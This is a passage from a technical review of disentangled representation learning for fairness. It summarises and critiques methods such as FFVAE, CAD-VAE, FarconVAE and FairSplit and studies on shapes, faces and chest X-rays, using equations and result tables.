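| from the correlated data | no control over the factors | 360 |
| uniformly from its full range | a hidden common cause, and control over either factor | 720 |
| uniformly for the cause, within the correlation for the effect | one factor causes the other | 300 |

On Shapes3D, all three disentangled the factors much better than unsupervised training did, and many models had a perfect DCI score. In the third case, this held even for a band of σ = 0.1, narrower than any in the unsupervised experiments. Unfairness between the correlated factors was also far lower than for unsupervised models. Since the labels were correlated to the same degree, this is the study's best evidence that entangled codes add to unfairness under correlation. But it doesn't separate the effect of disentanglement from that of accuracy, which the 2019 study tried to do.

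The result that needs no control over the factors is the most promising for real data, but it still depends on exceptions to the correlation. With σ = 0.2, objects at a given camera angle still vary somewhat in size. If every size came with exactly one angle, no pair could differ in one without differing in the other. Träuble and colleagues also tested pairs only on Shapes3D and correlated only two factors at a time, leaving nonlinear correlations and correlations among many factors to future work.

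For social attributes, the main obstacle is still finding suitable pairs. Nobody can change a person's sex or race and keep everything else the same, and Träuble and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such interventions may be impossible where fairness is at stake. Separating race from income, for example, would require pairs of people who differ in race but not in income, and somebody would have to decide which people count as otherwise alike.

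### Why independence is the wrong goal

Labels for every attribute don't solve the problem by themselves. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, train encoders with full labels and reserve a group of slots, or subspace, for each attribute. A common way to keep the subspaces z₁ and z₂ separate is to minimise the mutual information between them, I(z₁; z₂). Funke and colleagues prove that this must fail for correlated attributes s₁ and s₂:

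if I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for at least one k.

When attributes s₁ and s₂ are correlated, independent subspaces z₁ and z₂ can't both fully determine their own attributes. If they did, z₁ would reveal s₁, which is informative about s₂ and therefore about z₂, so the subspaces would share information. Two balanced yes/no attributes that match in 90% of images share 0.53 bits of information, and independent subspaces must together lose at least that much information about their attributes.

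Funke and colleagues illustrated the drawback with a small linear regression in which two attributes have a correlation of 0.8 and the model receives a noisy measurement of each. They calculated how much of the variance in the attributes three kinds of model can explain, first with the same correlation as in training and then with none.

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
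| accurate predictions only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| accurate predictions and independent subspaces | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| accurate predictions and conditionally independent subspaces | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The first model predicts each attribute as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other attribute's measurement. It uses the other measurement to compensate for noise in the first, which helps only while the correlation lasts. If the other attribute is sensitive, the model's predictions of the target therefore depend partly on group membership. The second model overcorrects by giving the other measurement a weight of −0.46, which makes the predictions independent although the true values aren't.

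The first model's behaviour also matters for the correction with 100 labels, because a linear regression fitted to correlated labels can reintroduce some of the correlation if the slots are noisy. The neural network version avoids this by using labelled images with independent factors.

The third objective requires independence only among examples that share an attribute value:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

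The subspaces for height and foot length, for instance, may be correlated across all people because height and foot length are correlated. Among people of the same height, however, the height subspace should contain no further information about the foot length subspace.

Suppose z₁ holds the target and z₂ determines the sensitive attribute. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, any classifier that uses only z₁ satisfies demographic parity. If they are independent given the target, such a classifier satisfies equalized odds. Replacing the first condition with the second keeps the code accurate when the factors are correlated, but changes the kind of fairness it can provide from demographic parity to equalized odds.

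### A test on smiling men and women

Conditional mutual information is too hard to calculate for images, so Funke and colleagues train a second network to detect dependence between the subspaces. They group the images in a batch by the value of one attribute. Within each group, they combine that attribute's subspace from one image with the remaining subspaces from another. They train the second network to distinguish these shuffled codes from real ones, and they train the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. If the encoder succeeds, the subspaces are independent within each group.

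One test used CelebA, with training photographs selected so that most men smiled and most women didn't. The correlations between sex and smiling were as high as 0.8. An encoder trained only for accuracy failed to recognise 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% with conditional independence.

That is a large improvement for the group that the correlation hurts most, but one error in four is still a lot. The method helped most at medium and high correlations and did no harm at low ones. The encoder with unconditionally independent subspaces did well on test images where the correlation was reversed, but that result was misleading because the encoder did poorly on images with the same correlation as the training data.

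In another experiment, each image contained two handwritten digits, either 3 or 8, partly hidden by blotches of noise. Matching pairs were more common in training. When the digits were easy to see, training for accuracy alone worked well. As the blotches grew, the encoder relied more on the other digit, and accuracy fell when the correlation changed. This agrees with the earlier argument that a classifier does not need the sensitive attribute if the image determines the target.

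The method needs labels for the attributes, though it still beat the alternatives on CelebA when each attribute had fewer labels. It handles only categorical attributes, and it needs more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. Someone must also decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. The method conflicts with the VAE objective, which pushes all slots towards full independence, so Funke and colleagues used other encoders.

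### A separate code for shared information

*CAD-VAE* (2025) keeps the VAE and adds a part of the code, z_R, for information related to both the target and the sensitive attribute. The other parts are z_Y for the target, z_S for the sensitive attribute, and z_X for everything else. The target classifier uses z_Y and z_R. With smiling as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute, swapping z_S and z_R between photographs also changed related features, adding make-up to women's faces and moustaches to men's.

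The method aims to make predictions of the target and the sensitive attribute independent given z_R, but its loss drops the conditioning on z_R. It trains the encoder so that z_S alone doesn't reveal the target and z_Y alone doesn't reveal the sensitive attribute. The derivation justifies this as minimising a lower bound, but a quantity can stay high while its lower bound falls, as Funke and colleagues point out for mutual information in general.

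The paper compares it with six other methods on four datasets. The gaps in the table measure violations of each criterion, so smaller gaps are better.

| Dataset | Equalized odds gap, CAD-VAE | Equalized odds gap, best of the others | Demographic parity gap, CAD-VAE | Demographic parity gap, best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.112 | 0.051 |
| UTKFace | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
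| Dogs and Cats | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.076 | 0.081 | 0.118 | 0.092 |

CAD-VAE has the lowest equalized odds gap on every dataset but the lowest demographic parity gap on none, so the paper's claim of consistently leading fairness results holds for only one of its two criteria. This pattern is to be expected because the classifier can use the shared information in z_R, which can carry group differences into the predictions. On each dataset, the method with the lowest parity gap was less accurate than CAD-VAE.

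### Defining disentanglement for dependent factors

If correlated factors make independent slots undesirable, "disentangled" needs a definition that doesn't rely on independence. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) gives the example of a banana, whose shape suggests the colour yellow. A slot that holds only shape is therefore still informative about colour, so a rule that each slot can be informative about only one factor would reject even a code that separates the factors perfectly.

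They propose two conditions for a slot z_j and its factor y_i:

I(z_j; x | y_i) = 0 (minimality) and I(y_i; x | z_j) = 0 (sufficiency).

A slot is minimal if it reveals nothing more about the image once its factor is known. It is sufficient if it contains everything the image reveals about that factor. The banana slot is both minimal and sufficient, because its information about colour comes entirely from the shape. If the target's slot is minimal, it has the same distribution in every group within each true label, so a classifier that uses only this slot satisfies the fairness criterion of equalized odds.

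Real codes only partly meet these conditions. Almudévar and Ortega measure minimality as the share of a slot's information that is about its main factor, I(z_j; y_i) / I(z_j; x). They measure sufficiency as the share of the factor's information that the best slot captures.

The minimality score can mislead a fairness auditor because it can improve when the sensitive and target factors are correlated, even if a slot leaks just as much about the sensitive attribute. Suppose a slot stores both a balanced yes/no target and a balanced yes/no sensitive attribute. If the two are independent, the slot holds 2 bits, of which 1 concerns the target, so its score is 0.50. If they match in 90% of cases, the slot holds only 1.47 bits and its score rises to 0.68, although it still reveals the sensitive attribute completely. Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise in such cases because the extra factor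 adds little new information.

The sufficiency and minimality scores were also tested against older scores on 36 trained encoders for each of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, with one to three correlated pairs of factors or one factor that depended on all the others. Sufficiency consistently predicted how accurately a classifier given 1,000 examples could recover a factor from a single slot, while the older scores became much less reliable as dependence increased. Minimality best predicted whether a slot stays unchanged when other factors change. That property matters for fairness, but the tests did not measure unfairness.

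Almudévar and Ortega cite two other definitions that relax independence differently. The causal definition by Suter and colleagues (2019) is based on how a slot responds to interventions on the factors. The criterion by Roth and colleagues (2023) depends on which combinations of values can occur, regardless of how often they do, so height and foot length may be correlated as long as every combination remains possible. Almudévar and Ortega also tested a VAE encoder trained with this criterion.

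## Separating sensitive information with attribute labels

When training data include labels for the sensitive attribute, researchers can reserve part of the code for that attribute. They train the encoder to keep the attribute out of the rest of the code, then discard the reserved part before fitting a classifier.

Unsupervised training on images can't determine which slot will hold which factor, but a label can tie an attribute to a chosen slot. Labels also let a team check whether the separation worked, instead of choosing blindly among random seeds. The encoder's task is easier too, because it only has to separate the sensitive attributes from everything else. Floor colour and object size can share a slot if neither is sensitive. However, this approach requires that somebody has recorded the sensitive attribute.

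### The Flexibly Fair VAE

Earlier methods for learning fair representations made developers choose one sensitive attribute before training. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) introduced the Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), which trains with labels for several sensitive attributes and lets users decide later which ones to remove. A hospital could remove sex for one prediction task, and both sex and age for another, without retraining the encoder.

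The encoder turns an input x into a code with two parts, [z, b]. The sensitive part, b, has one slot for each yes/no attribute, so b₁ might hold sex and b₂ age group. The other part, z, holds everything else. FFVAE is trained to make z independent of every slot in b, to make the slots in b independent of one another, and to make each b_j highly informative about its attribute a_j. The slots within z may depend on one another, since nobody needs to remove them separately.

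If b₁ fully determines a person's sex and z is independent of b₁, then z must also be independent of sex. Neither condition is enough alone. If b₁ contained only random noise, it would be independent of z, but z could still encode sex. Without independence, z could contain a second copy of the information even if b₁ encoded sex perfectly.

### The four terms of the objective

Training maximises

E_{q(z,b|x)}[log p(x|z,b) + α log p(a|b)] − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) Π_j q(b_j)) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b)).

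The first term, log p(x|z,b), rewards accurate reconstruction, as in any VAE. The decoder receives both z and b, so it can use b to reconstruct features related to sex even when z contains no information about sex.

The second term, α log p(a|b), increases when b predicts the sensitive labels better. FFVAE uses each slot b_j directly as a score and computes the probability that a_j is 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−b_j)), so a value of 2 gives a probability of 88%. Because FFVAE predicts a_j from b_j alone, maximizing this term pushes the encoder to put information about a_j in b_j. A larger α strengthens this alignment between slot and label.

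The third term, weighted by γ, penalises dependence both between z and b and among the slots of b. It is a version of total correlation that treats z as a single block. The last term is the usual VAE penalty, with a normal prior for z and a uniform prior for b.

If α is 0, the labels have no effect on training, and the method reduces to FactorVAE. If γ is 0, the encoder learns to predict the attributes, but the training objective does not reward removing them from z.

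FFVAE estimates the third term as FactorVAE does, with a second network, the adversary, that compares real and fake codes. Each fake code combines z from one image with b₁ from another and b₂ from a third. In real codes for photographs of faces, a beard recorded in z usually goes with "male" in b₁. In the fake codes this link disappears. The adversary learns to output the probability d that a code is real, and its log-odds approximate the quantity inside the KL divergence:

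ln[d / (1 − d)] ≈ ln[q(z,b) / (q(z) Π_j q(b_j))].

The estimate of dependence is the adversary's log-odds that a code is real, averaged over real codes. If the adversary outputs 0.5 for every code, it can't distinguish real codes from fake ones, and the estimate is 0. If it outputs 0.8 for every real code, the estimate is ln 4, or about 1.39. The encoder and the adversary take turns updating, and the encoder is trained to make real codes look like fake ones. A weak adversary can fail to detect dependence that a later classifier will find.

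### Removing attributes after training

To make predictions fair with respect to sex, a user deletes b₁ or replaces it with random noise, then trains a classifier on what remains. For a combination such as "women over 60", the user deletes both b₁ and b₂. If all the blocks are independent, the remaining code is independent of both attributes together, so any classifier trained on it satisfies demographic parity for the combined groups as well. This step requires no sensitive labels for the new data.

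The limit that Funke and colleagues proved also applies here. If sex and age group are correlated in the training data, b₁ and b₂ can't be both independent and perfectly informative. Similarly, if the target is correlated with a sensitive attribute, z must lose some information about the target.

### Tests on shapes, neighbourhoods and faces

For each test, the researchers trained an encoder, froze it, and fitted a small neural network to predict a target that the encoder had not seen as a label. They measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference in positive prediction rates between two groups:

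Δ_DP = |p(ŷ = 1 | a = 1) − p(ŷ = 1 | a = 0)|.

With two groups of equal size, this gap is twice the unfairness score from the shape benchmarks.

The first dataset, DSpritesUnfair, is a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. The encoder trained with labels for shape and size, and the classifier predicted whether the object was in the left or right half of the image. When the sensitive attribute was size, which is unrelated to position, every method had high accuracy and a small gap.

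With shape as the sensitive attribute, FFVAE removed almost the whole gap and lost very little accuracy. None of the baselines reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. For β-VAE and FactorVAE, the researchers removed the slot that correlated most with shape, so these methods also used labels, but only after training. Another baseline, FFVAE with γ set to 0, trained on the labels without an independence penalty. On this dataset, neither the labels nor the penalty reduced the gap much without the other.

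The researchers also trained a classifier to recover shape from the code after removing the shape slot. This became harder as α increased, so the labels improved the separation as well as showing which slot to delete. The Mutual Information Gap, measured on ordinary dSprites images with independent factors, also rose with α. A larger γ improved this score when α was 300 or more, but worsened it when α was lower, probably because training became unstable.

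Communities and Crime is a table of 120 statistics for each of 1,994 neighbourhoods. The target was the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attributes, which are somewhat correlated, were the share of Black residents, their average income, and the share of residents who don't speak English well. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines at a given gap, though not for every combination of attributes. The paper attributes the higher accuracy to the extra information in the sensitive labels, which is a benefit of the labels rather than of disentanglement.

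On CelebA, the classifier predicted heavy make-up, and the sensitive attributes were "male", "chubby" and "eyeglasses". The researchers compared FFVAE with β-VAE on the three attributes and on 12 combinations of two. Neither method was better overall. For men without glasses, FFVAE was more accurate at every gap size. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses, FFVAE found no solution with a small gap.

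The CelebA classifiers were trained on random samples from the encoder's distributions. When they were trained on the means instead, accuracy rose but the parity gaps grew much larger. So some of the apparent fairness may come from sampling noise that hides sensitive information still in the code.

### Splitting the code with pairs of examples

FFVAE's adversary did not scale well to CelebA, so the CelebA experiments used the sampling estimate from β-TCVAE instead. Other methods avoid an adversary by comparing pairs of examples.

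In *Group-Disentangled Representation Learning with Weakly-Supervised Regularization*, Tran, Khasahmadi and colleagues (2021) use pairs of images that share a whole group of factors. For Shapes3D, one group contains the object's colour, size and shape, and the other contains the floor colour, wall colour and camera angle. Each pair is labelled with the group it shares, but not with the values of any factor. Their method, GroupVAE, adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the two images' codes for the shared group. Training alternates between the two kinds of pair because, with only one kind, the encoder could satisfy the penalty by giving every image the same code for that group.

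Tran and colleagues also propose group-MIG, which measures whether each group of factors ends up in its own block of the code. GroupVAE's median score was 0.60 on Shapes3D and 0.54 on dSprites, compared with 0.47 and 0.14 for the best earlier group method. Its ordinary MIG on Shapes3D was 0.31, against 0.56 for Ada-GVAE, so the factors within each block remained more mixed. This mixing does not harm fairness if the target and the sensitive factor belong to different blocks. It is worse for factors to be well separated but in the wrong blocks, as in a code Tran and colleagues show with a MIG of 0.76 but a group-MIG of 0.34. Discarding the "sensitive" block of such a code could leave the sensitive factor in place.

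FarconVAE, from *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022), trains on pairs of examples with the same target label but different sensitive attributes. It gives each example a non-sensitive code z_x and a sensitive code z_s. Training pulls the two non-sensitive codes together, pushes the two sensitive codes apart, and pushes each example's z_x away from its z_s. If D is the KL divergence between two codes, averaged over both directions, the loss adds D for the pair of codes that should match and e^(−D) for each pair that should differ. A variant replaces e^(−D) with 1/(1 + D).

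FarconVAE also swaps the non-sensitive codes, z_x, within a pair and requires the decoder to reconstruct the original examples. The reconstruction works only if z_x contains nothing specific to one group. Because the pairs share a target label, the method aims to give z_x the same distribution in every group within each true label. That supports equalized odds, but z_x can still reveal the sensitive attribute through the target when base rates differ between groups.

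To measure how much sensitive information remained in z_x, Oh and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the sensitive attribute from it. On Adult, a table of census records with income as the target, the classifier identified gender with 67.4% accuracy. Always answering "male" would do equally well, since *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) counts 67.5% of the people in Adult as men. Oh and colleagues instead compare their result with 50% for random guessing. With the code from a plain VAE, accuracy was only 66%, so this test barely distinguishes protected codes from unprotected ones.

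The results on images are more informative. In the YaleB face photographs, the target is the person's identity and the sensitive attribute is one of five lighting conditions. FarconVAE identified 91% of faces, while the linear classifier recovered the lighting 18% to 20% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, accuracy for the sensitive attribute fell from 87% to 52%, and accuracy for the target rose from 90% to 95%. However, a linear classifier can't detect every kind of remaining sensitive information.

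### CAD-VAE and the choice of criterion

In *CAD-VAE*, the target part z_Y, the sensitive part z_S and the shared part z_R have 32 slots each, and the remaining 416 slots hold everything else.

The target classifier uses both z_Y and z_R during training, but the researchers trained a new classifier on z_Y alone for the published comparison. The parity gaps in that comparison must therefore come from group differences within z_Y, not from z_R.

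The comparison includes FFVAE. The table shows results on CelebA for four targets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The equalized odds gap is the larger of two differences between groups, one among people who have the target property and one among people who don't.

| Target | Accuracy, FFVAE | Accuracy, CAD-VAE | Equalized odds gap, FFVAE | Equalized odds gap, CAD-VAE | Parity gap, FFVAE | Parity gap, CAD-VAE |
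|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.892 | 0.923 | 0.076 | 0.021 | 0.072 | 0.112 |
| Blond hair | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.301 | 0.105 | 0.201 | 0.137 |
| Attractive | 0.749 | 0.773 | 0.359 | 0.268 | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| Young | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.281 | 0.151 | 0.195 | 0.155 |

For all four targets, CAD-VAE is more accurate than FFVAE and has a smaller equalized odds gap. FFVAE has the smaller demographic parity gap only for smiling. The researchers tuned every method for equalized odds, which puts FFVAE at a disadvantage because it is designed for demographic parity. Both methods leave large gaps for "attractive".

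The paper gives no numbers for how well a classifier can recover gender from z_Y. It shows only two-dimensional maps of codes for coloured digits, where the digits form clusters and the colours look evenly mixed.

### FairSplit

FairSplit, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, starts from an ordinary classification network and has no decoder. It uses a mask of zeros and ones to divide the network's code into a Fair Space and a Sensitive Space. The final classifier receives only the Fair Space. FairSplit does not fix the size of either space in advance.

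For each slot j, the algorithm measures how much the values vary among examples with the same target label, V_j^(y), and among examples from the same sensitive group, V_j^(s). It then computes

b_j = V_j^(s) / (V_j^(y) + V_j^(s)),

averages this over recent batches, and assigns the slot to the Fair Space if the result is above 0.5. A slot with a variance of 2 within target classes and 6 within sensitive groups gets 0.75. Its values cluster by target rather than by group, so it goes to the Fair Space.

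Such a slot can still contain sensitive information. FairSplit therefore adds a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that can also detect nonlinear relationships. Training lowers the HSIC between the Fair Space and the sensitive attribute and raises it between the Sensitive Space and that attribute.

For a linear final classifier, Shkabrii and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between groups in the classifier's average outputs:

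gap ≤ c B √(K d_f) √HSIC.

Here d_f is the number of slots in the Fair Space, K is the number of target labels, B is the classifier's largest weight, and c depends on the group sizes. Reducing the dependence or the number of slots lowers the limit. In trained models, the limit was about twice the real gap on Adult but 14 times the gap on COMPAS, a reoffending dataset whose smallest group contains 5% of the people.

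The next table compares an ordinary network with FairSplit. Accuracy means average precision, or the F1 score for UTKFace, and all figures are percentages. The last three columns show how accurately a linear or nonlinear classifier, called a probe, recovers the sensitive attribute from the code that the target classifier receives. These probe scores weight all groups equally, so always guessing the largest group scores no better than chance.

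| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Parity gap | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | gender | 76.7 → 72.9 | 19.4 → 1.0 | 71.7 → 60.5 | 79.1 → 78.5 | 50 |
| CelebA | gender | 84.5 → 80.4 | 52.8 → 18.3 | 85.7 → 88.2 | – → 94.5 | 50 |
| UTKFace | race, three groups | 73.8 → 70.4 | 27.9 → 12.6 | 69.4 → 48.9 | 68.2 → 60.6 | 33 |
| COMPAS | gender and age, four groups | 69.1 → 66.8 | 35.2 → 16.8 | 45.1 → 25.3 | 48.5 → 35.2 | 25 |

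The parity gap falls by at least half on every dataset, while accuracy drops by two to four points. The drop in accuracy is partly due to how Shkabrii and colleagues chose the settings. They picked the setting with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's accuracy on validation data.

The Fair Space still contains much sensitive information. On Adult, the nonlinear probe recovers gender almost as well as before. On CelebA, where the target is "attractive", even the linear probe does slightly better on the Fair Space than on the ordinary code, although the parity gap has shrunk by two thirds. A probe is trained to find the combination of slots that best reveals gender, while the target classifier uses a different one.

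When Shkabrii and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a nonlinear one, the parity gap on CelebA rose from 18.3 to 23.1. This fits the probe results, because a nonlinear classifier can use information that a linear one misses. An ordinary network with the same nonlinear classifier had a gap of 53.7, so most of the improvement remained.

Like FFVAE's code, a Fair Space can be reused for a new task. Shkabrii and colleagues trained one to predict high cheekbones from the features of CLIP, a large pretrained image model. They then fitted a new linear classifier, without gender labels, to predict whether a person is young. The parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for the same procedure without FairSplit, but average precision fell from 96.5% to 93.1%.

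Another experiment varied only the correlation between smiling and gender. FairSplit reduced average precision by 0.9 points when the base rates differed by 5 points, and by 6.7 points when they differed by 45. In the 45-point case, a parity gap of 20.3 remained.

### Chest X-rays

Medical images are a harder test because nobody can point to the pixels that contain a patient's age or ethnicity. In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (October 2026) tested a model with separate disease and demographic codes on four yes/no diagnoses in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. One encoder feeds two small networks, each of which produces one of the codes. The researchers train the demographic code with labels for age, sex and ethnicity, and discard it after training.

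Two penalties separate the disease code from the demographic code. The first reduces correlations between their slots, separately for patients with and without the disease. The second makes the distances between patients less similar across the two codes, so that patients who are close in the demographic code need not be close in the disease code. A further term pulls together the disease codes of patients with the same diagnosis but different demographics. It gives more weight to pairs with similar disease patterns, because patients with the same diagnosis can have quite different X-rays.

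The test set contained 34,809 images from eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Averaged over the four diagnoses, the equalized odds gap fell from 15.4% to 10.9%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of how well the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, fell only from 83.8% to 83.4%. The AUC gap between groups narrowed from 6.0 to 5.0 points.

But most of the demographic information remained in the disease code:

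| Attribute | Ordinary model | Disease code after separation | Drop in points | Share of the excess over 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, under or over 60 | 72.3% | 69.4% | 2.9 | 13% |
| Sex | 86.2% | 82.5% | 3.7 | 10% |
| Ethnicity, White or non-White | 62.0% | 59.4% | 2.7 | 22% |

These figures are plain accuracies, so chance accuracy is the share of patients in the larger group, which is at least 50% with two groups. Sun and colleagues don't report that share. If 55% of the patients were male, the disease code would still predict sex 27.5 points better than chance. For ethnicity, the remaining advantage over chance could be very small. The drops for age and sex are also no larger than the standard deviation across the four diagnoses, about four points for each.

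Sun and colleagues introduce another measure, which compares the distances between patients in the disease code with those in a separate demographic code. By this measure, their method removed 59% of the demographic structure. This large drop is compatible with the small change in prediction accuracy because a classifier can predict sex from a few directions of the code even when sex has little influence on the overall pattern of distances.

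*Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) selects regions of the image instead of dividing a finished code. It cuts an X-ray into patches, and a learned mask keeps those that best match a text representation of the diagnosis. An adversary learns to predict race, or race and gender together, from the selected patches, while the encoder learns to prevent this. The task was to identify X-rays with no abnormality, because an error there can delay treatment.

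The main fairness measure divides the lowest true positive rate among the groups by the highest, so 1 is best. For racial groups, an ordinary network of the same type scored 0.767 on the MIMIC-CXR dataset and 0.751 on CheXpert, and these scores rose to 0.870 and 0.803. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on MIMIC-CXR and 2.2 points on CheXpert. But the ratio of the lowest group accuracy to the highest got slightly worse on both datasets, from 0.943 to 0.922 and from 0.938 to 0.927.

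Rashid and colleagues don't report how well a probe can recover race from the selected patches. One term in their loss function rewards accurate prediction of race from these patches and another is meant to prevent it, so a probe would be needed to see which has the stronger effect.

### How much comes from the labels

In these methods, the labels define what the encoder has to separate, so no experiment can cleanly divide the credit between labels and disentanglement. But ablations, which remove one component at a time, can show whether splitting the code adds anything to a simpler penalty that uses the same labels. FairSplit has the clearest ablation:

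| Version | Parity gap on CelebA | Parity gap on UTKFace |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 52.8 | 27.9 |
| HSIC penalty on the whole code, no split | 26.6 | 17.8 |
| Penalty and split, no training of the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 12.6 |
| Full FairSplit without the penalty on the Fair Space | 51.7 | 33.4 |

The penalty on an undivided code accounts for 76% of the total reduction in the gap on CelebA and 66% on UTKFace. Splitting the code provides the rest. It barely changes accuracy on CelebA but lowers it by 1.4 points on UTKFace. A stronger penalty on the undivided code might have achieved part of that remaining reduction. Without the penalty, splitting the code gave no reliable benefit, and on UTKFace the gap was larger than for the ordinary network.

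Separation mattered more in the October X-ray study. Training the demographic code from labels, with no penalty to keep it apart from the disease code, gave an equalized odds gap of 16.7%, worse than the ordinary model's 15.4%. Adding the two separation penalties lowered the gap to 14.3%. Adding only the terms that align patients across groups raised it to 17.7%, but using both lowered it to 10.9%. The demographic labels therefore improved on the ordinary model only when training included the separation penalties.

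*CAD-VAE* has a similar ablation on FACET, a set of photographs for testing fairness in computer vision. With only the basic VAE and classification losses, which already use both kinds of label, average accuracy was 51 points higher than accuracy for the worst group. The full method reduced this difference to 0.6 points. Removing either the loss that limits leakage between z_Y and z_S or the one that controls z_R raised it to at least 40 points.

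In Stride-Net, matching patches to the diagnosis text raised the true positive ratio on MIMIC-CXR only from 0.767 to 0.779. The mask and the adversary together raised it to 0.870, but Rashid and colleagues did not test them separately. The adversary, which uses the race labels, could account for most of this improvement.

Shkabrii and colleagues also tested FairSplit with wrong or missing gender labels. On CelebA, the ordinary network's parity gap was 52.8. FairSplit's gap was 53.4 when the labels were randomly shuffled and 53.1 when 30% of them were wrong, so it gave no benefit in either case. When 30% of the labels were missing, the gap was 28.0, so much of the benefit remained. A team with incomplete records may therefore do better to leave uncertain labels blank than to guess them.

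## From rendered shapes to photographs

On Shapes3D, encoders trained on pairs of images can separate the factors almost perfectly without sensitive labels. The factors in photographs of people are much harder to separate, and it is doubtful whether any encoder trained without such labels separates them at all.

### How faces differ from shapes

Six known factors determine every pixel of a Shapes3D image. CelebA, the usual test set for faces, has 40 yes/no labels per photograph, such as "bangs", "male" and "eyeglasses", but none for the colour of the background or the direction of the light. A score such as DCI Disentanglement can check a slot only against factors that someone has labelled. If a slot stores both glasses and lighting, and only glasses have a label, the slot gets a perfect 1. Conversely, "blond hair" and "black hair" are two labels for one factor, hair colour, so a slot that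 holds only hair colour seems to mix two factors.

Wall colour is a single setting in a renderer, but a social attribute such as gender shows in a person's hair, make-up, beard and jaw, each of which is also a factor in its own right. Suppose 30% of the men in a dataset have a beard and none of the women do. A code could store beards in one slot, make-up in another and hair length in a third, without any mixing, and the beard slot would still reveal with certainty that those 30% are men. Deleting a separate "gender" slot wouldn't change that. Whether such a code counts as disentangled depends on whether the list of factors contains gender, or beards and make-up, or both.

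The labels are also annotators' judgements of whether the person in each picture was "young", "chubby" or "attractive", so a slot that predicts "attractive" partly reflects the annotators' taste. Even the "male" label records how a face looked in one photograph, so a fairness test that uses it compares groups as the annotators saw them.

Finally, ten latent dimensions are too few for photographs of faces. CelebA labels 40 attributes, and these leave much of each picture undescribed. Researchers therefore use longer codes for faces, which means more dimensions could encode a sensitive attribute.

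### A score for partly labelled faces

Yeats, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NashAE*, proposed a score that needs only yes/no labels, the Total AUROC Difference (TAD). For each attribute, they measure how well every slot detects it on its own, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for a useless slot and 1 for a perfect detector. TAD adds up the gaps between the best slot and the runner-up:

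TAD = Σ_i (a₁,ᵢ − a₂,ᵢ),

where a₁,ᵢ and a₂,ᵢ are the two largest areas for attribute i. The idea is close to that of MIG, but TAD is a sum, not an average, and doesn't run from 0 to 1. Five attributes with a gap of 0.19 each are enough for a TAD of 0.95.

Yeats and colleagues counted an attribute as captured if any slot detected it with an area of 0.75 or more. Their models captured an average of 1.3 to 5.3 attributes, depending on the method and its settings. Their method, which trains an autoencoder so that no slot can be predicted from the others, had the highest TAD at 0.543, compared with 0.351 for the best β-VAE and 0.285 for the best FactorVAE. An ordinary autoencoder captured the most attributes, but its TAD was only 0.235 because the second-best slot for an attribute was often nearly as good as the best.

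*From Core to Detail* (2026), which applies TAD to a newer type of model, explains that TAD also requires each attribute it counts to be nearly independent of the others, sharing at most 20% of its entropy with any one of them. "Male" probably fails this test, since many women in CelebA and almost no men wear lipstick. If so, the standard score for faces leaves out the attribute that fairness studies on CelebA use most.

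A high TAD also doesn't mean that deleting the best slot removes the attribute. Suppose one slot detects "male" with an area of 0.90 and ten others have areas of 0.70 each. The gap is 0.20, just as it would be if only one other slot had an area of 0.70. But if the ten weaker slots follow bell curves of equal width in both groups and are independent within each group, a classifier that combines them reaches 0.95, so it recovers gender better than the deleted slot did.

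### Unfairness, diversity and the failure on CelebA

In *α-TCVAE*, Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024) measured disentanglement and unfairness on shapes and faces. They trained six kinds of VAE on Shapes3D, Cars3D, rendered teapots, the photographed version of MPI3D, and CelebA. Their method, α-TCVAE, combines the β-VAE penalty with a second penalty that encourages every slot to carry information. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the balance, and α = 0 gives β-VAE.

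Meo and colleagues also measured the diversity of the models' generated images with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different images in a set. Across models and five random seeds, unfairness was lower when diversity and DCI were higher. They show the strength of these correlations only in plots and interpret the result as agreeing with the 2019 fairness study.

This study's support is weaker than it seems because its DCI score combines disentanglement with completeness and informativeness (how accurately a predictor recovers the factors from the code). That accuracy could explain the score's link to fairness, and the study doesn't adjust for it.

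The most encouraging result came from MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm, where α-TCVAE improved most clearly on the other methods in both disentanglement and unfairness. It was also the only method to beat an ordinary VAE by a significant margin on single-neuron classification, a stricter score that assigns each factor its own neuron. But even these photographs have known, independent factors.

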